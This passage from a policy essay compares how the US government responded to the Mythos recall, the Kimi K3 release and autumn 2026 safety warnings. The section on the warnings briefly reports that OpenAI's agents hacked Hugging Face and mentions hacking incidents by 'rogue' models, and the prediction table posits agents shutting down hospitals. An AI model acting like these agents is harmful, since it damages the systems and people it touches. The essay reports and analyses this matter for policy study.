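Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* says that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, raised the concerns with the White House, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. It also notes that a week earlier, Trump had issued a security memorandum meant to stop any company from disabling an AI system that American forces depend on. Yet his government then made Anthropic disable Mythos for close allies, some of whom were using it to find weaknesses in critical systems.

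Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing, and to a larger intervention than Biden's order. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reposted CNBC report that also describes officials choosing who gets early access. Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In October it was still unclear which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

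Most likely, Mythos made officials take hacking by AI seriously, and they dealt with it in the improvised way that Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy". Some observers doubt that safety was the motive. A contributor to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the withdrawal was another round in the administration's feud with Anthropic. The feud may well have made officials harsher, but it doesn't explain why they also held back an OpenAI model, since they had no such quarrel with OpenAI. The tests count as safety resources under the definition used here, as does the clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration launched in July. A secret standard hardly counts as a binding rule, because no developer or court can hold the government to it.

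### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which came close to the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and became the largest open-weight model so far when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

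There is some reason to doubt the estimate of "weeks", which came within days of the release. CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek's V4 Pro much further behind than the tests chosen by the company suggested. The *South China Morning Post*, which published Chow's article, also belongs to Alibaba, one of Moonshot's backers. But as with R1, people's beliefs about the gap mattered immediately, whether or not they were accurate.

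The reaction to K3 closely resembled the reaction to R1. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) reports that investors again asked whether clever Chinese engineering had weakened the case for America's vast spending on data centres, while analysts again expected demand for computing power to keep rising. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of copying Claude, so anyone who wanted to attribute K3 to theft could do so at once. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes an argument in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should ban Chinese open models. A ban could stop American companies from building on K3 but, as with R1, could not recall the weights.

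K3 also changed the argument about American testing. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), published on 30 June, had warned that limits on releases could slow American companies and give Chinese rivals a victory. K3 supported that warning, because anyone denied access to an American model could soon download a Chinese one nearly as strong. Chow lists how tightly to control access to American models as one of three hard questions facing Washington, along with restricting Chinese models at home and spreading American AI abroad.

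K3 did not make the administration drop its testing policy. Officials finished the framework a week or two after Moonshot published the model's weights, though the secrecy around it makes it impossible to tell whether they softened the terms. Safety talks with Beijing also went ahead within two months, despite the accusations of theft. The scandal at Nvidia did more than K3 to bring about the tighter rules on rented chips that followed in November.

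### The warnings of autumn 2026 and the talks with China

The last shock came from a researcher's departure rather than a new model. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that public attention to AI risk rose sharply. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

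Hinton and Bengio had given much the same warnings in 2023, but the new ones followed a summer of incidents. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and the Center for American Progress wrote of numerous hacking incidents by "rogue" models. People who had read about those incidents then heard insiders say that worse was possible. This is close to the pattern that DeLeo and colleagues describe, in which accumulated experience opens a window.

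Trump's response was mixed. On 14 September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The same day, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for his next meeting with Xi. After the summit later that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported. On 4 October Trump set up a task force on superintelligence.

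The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating advanced AI by 4 December, but none had become law.

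Within three months, the warnings had contributed to talks, a task force and a good deal of drafting. A channel for reporting incidents is more than the 2024 talks in Geneva produced, and it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't oblige either country to test or delay anything.

### The five shocks side by side

| | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | R1 | Mythos | Kimi K3 | Autumn warnings |
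|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | American | Chinese | American | Chinese | Mostly American |
| **Main surprise** | Ability, then danger | Position | Danger | Position | Danger |
| **Harm shown by then** | Little | No new kind | Serious flaws in real software | Alleged copying | Hacking by AI agents |
| **Ready proposals** | Few | Chip controls, deregulation | Voluntary testing | Chip bills, bans on Chinese models | Bills in Congress, US–China talks |
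| **Messengers** | Scientists, company heads | Investors, politicians | Anthropic, Bessent | Investors, analysts | Departing safety staff |
| **Government's prior aims** | Some oversight | Win and deregulate | Win and deregulate | Win, with limits on releases | Win, with limits on releases |
| **Who gains if people see a danger** | Firms that can afford rules | Anthropic, supporters of chip controls | Security firms, careful developers | Moonshot's American rivals | Safety groups |
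| **Who gains if people see a race** | Chipmakers, big investors | Developers seeking money and fewer rules | Developers in a hurry to release | The same developers | Opponents of regulation |
| **Main response** | Both | Racing | Safety, after a delay | Mostly racing | Talks, but no new federal law |

Two comparisons are the most informative in the table because each holds something important constant. One is between Washington and California, which both faced the shock of R1. Trump's officials wrote a plan for winning a race, while California passed SB 53, whose sponsor and expert advisers were already at work before R1. The advisers' report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), stated that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". R1 itself cannot explain why the two governments responded differently, so their politics and the proposals they had ready must have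 mattered.

The second comparison is between Mythos and K3, which reached the same administration about three months apart. Mythos led officials to ask how to test and hold back American models. After K3, they had to ask whether the drawbacks of such limits were too great and whether to keep Chinese models out. The shock itself therefore matters too. This comparison can't show which of its features made the difference, because Mythos was American and dangerous, while K3 was Chinese and a surprise about countries' positions in the race.

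### Where each explanation fits worst

One explanation is that shocks from abroad lead to racing, as both Chinese cases did. ChatGPT fits this explanation worst, because it was an American model and still set off an intense race between Google and Microsoft. A shock's national origin may decide whether politicians talk about a race, but companies can start one without a foreign rival.

Whether the surprise was about position in the race or about danger explains the responses slightly better, since ChatGPT involved both kinds of surprise and got both responses. The postponement in May 2026 is the hardest case to explain this way, because officials had just learned of a new danger and the president still gave the lead over China as his reason for waiting. The autumn warnings also fit poorly, because they were almost entirely about danger and have produced no binding federal rule. A surprise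 about danger seems able to put safety on the agenda without leading to safety measures.

A shock can lead to safety measures without demonstrated harm. GPT-4 had hurt hardly anyone when governments agreed to meet at Bletchley. Harm doesn't guarantee such measures either, as Birkland's research on school shootings shows. It probably helps most with money and practical defences. Britain promised its institute more money after the hacking incidents, and the American order dealt with the kind of attack that Mythos had made easy to imagine. A speaker on a panel reported on by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said that the biggest event does not always drive new rules, and that timing, public pressure and the way shocks combine also matter.

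Existing proposals explain the form of a government's response to a shock better than they explain whether it favors safety or racing. After Mythos, officials built on CAISI's existing agreements, and after R1 they restricted a chip that Biden's staff had already considered restricting. But in early 2025 the administration also had proposals for testing models, including Anthropic's, and mostly did not adopt them. Congress had several bills to choose from in autumn 2026, but it may need more time, since three months is short for a major law.

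Access to the president seems to matter more than scientific standing in deciding whether a warning leads to safety measures. The best test is Bengio, who signed the letters of 2023, when governments listened. Few politicians took up his warning after R1, although his reputation had not fallen. Bessent could press the case for the June order from inside the government, and Sacks could delay it with a phone call. Trust in a messenger also depends on the listener. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the forced withdrawal in June on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering".

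The government's prior aims explain the response to R1 well, since nearly everyone in power used it to support what they already wanted. Mythos is a counterexample, because an administration hostile to AI regulation ended up deciding who could use new models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* disputes that this was a real change, arguing that Trump has always preferred to govern through broad personal discretion instead of ordinary rules and that the June order continues the habit. That describes his methods, but it doesn't explain why he intervened, since he could have used the same discretion to leave the models alone. Prior aims seem to limit how a government responds more than they determine whether it responds.

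The profit motive explains a lot of what people say after a shock. The companies that called for regulation in 2023 were two years later asking for federal protection from state laws. Zuckerberg and Musk, who both run companies that develop AI models, spoke to Trump before he postponed the order. Profit explains policy less well, since the order came back within two weeks and the government then kept Anthropic and OpenAI from selling products that were ready. Anthropic's first warning about Mythos is also hard to explain by self-interest alone, because although it was good publicity, the company gave up sales by keeping the model private.

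Several of these cases led to both safety work and faster racing. ChatGPT led to the first safety institutes and the investment boom. Trump's June order includes both a promise of testing and language about "global AI dominance", and the White House tried to limit Mythos while wanting it for the government. R1 led to tests of Chinese models as well as arguments for moving faster. A single label such as "racing" therefore leaves out part of what happened, and someone who gave more weight to the tests could label R1 differently.

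Five cases are not enough to show which cause matters most. If a coin toss decided whether each of the seven causes was present in each case, any given cause would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes, and the chance that at least one would match is 1 − (31/32)⁷, or about 20%. Real causes also overlap, which makes them harder to tell apart, and four of the five shocks happened under one president. Earlier shocks also affected later ones. For example, when K3 came out, Washington already had a testing policy to defend because of Mythos.

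The choice of cases is another weakness. All five were included because they attracted attention, which leaves out advances like o3, a larger step in ability than R1 that caused no comparable alarm. A study of what makes a shock lead to safety measures would ideally include advances that hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most in their predictions about events that have not happened yet. The table covers two hypothetical events. In the first, testers find that a Chinese open-weight model gives real help with making biological weapons, though nobody has used it for that. In the second, an American company's AI agents accidentally shut down a chain of hospitals.

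| If this matters most | Dangerous Chinese model | American agents shut down hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Bans and faster American development | Rules for American developers |
| **Position or danger** | Safety tests for all strong models | Safety tests for all strong models |
| **Demonstrated harm** | Concern, but little action | Strong and fast action |
| **Ready proposals** | Bans on Chinese models, more CAISI testing | One of the bills before Congress, or wider use of the June framework |
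| **Messengers** | Action if security officials raise the alarm, little if only researchers do | Action if the president's own advisers press for it |
| **Prior aims** | Limits on Chinese models only | Case-by-case orders, with no standing law |
| **Who profits** | American developers lobby for a ban | Developers lobby for voluntary rules, and mostly get them |

On most of these accounts, the hospital accident would lead to some safety response, so it would reveal less about causes. It would mainly show whether serious harm can lead Congress to pass a binding law, which no shock has yet done. DeLeo and colleagues' point about accumulated experience suggests that the chance of such a law is better than in 2023, because officials have now seen several warnings and have drafts to work from.

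The Chinese model would be the clearer test because it would show whether the US government was reacting to a model's danger or to its origin, which the five real cases mostly do not. If the government responded by testing every strong model, including American ones, for help with biological weapons, danger would seem to be the deciding factor. If it banned the Chinese model and sped up American releases, origin would seem to matter more. R1 weakly suggests the second outcome, because after Anthropic's warning about R1 and biological weapons, the government's best-publicised tests were of Chinese models.
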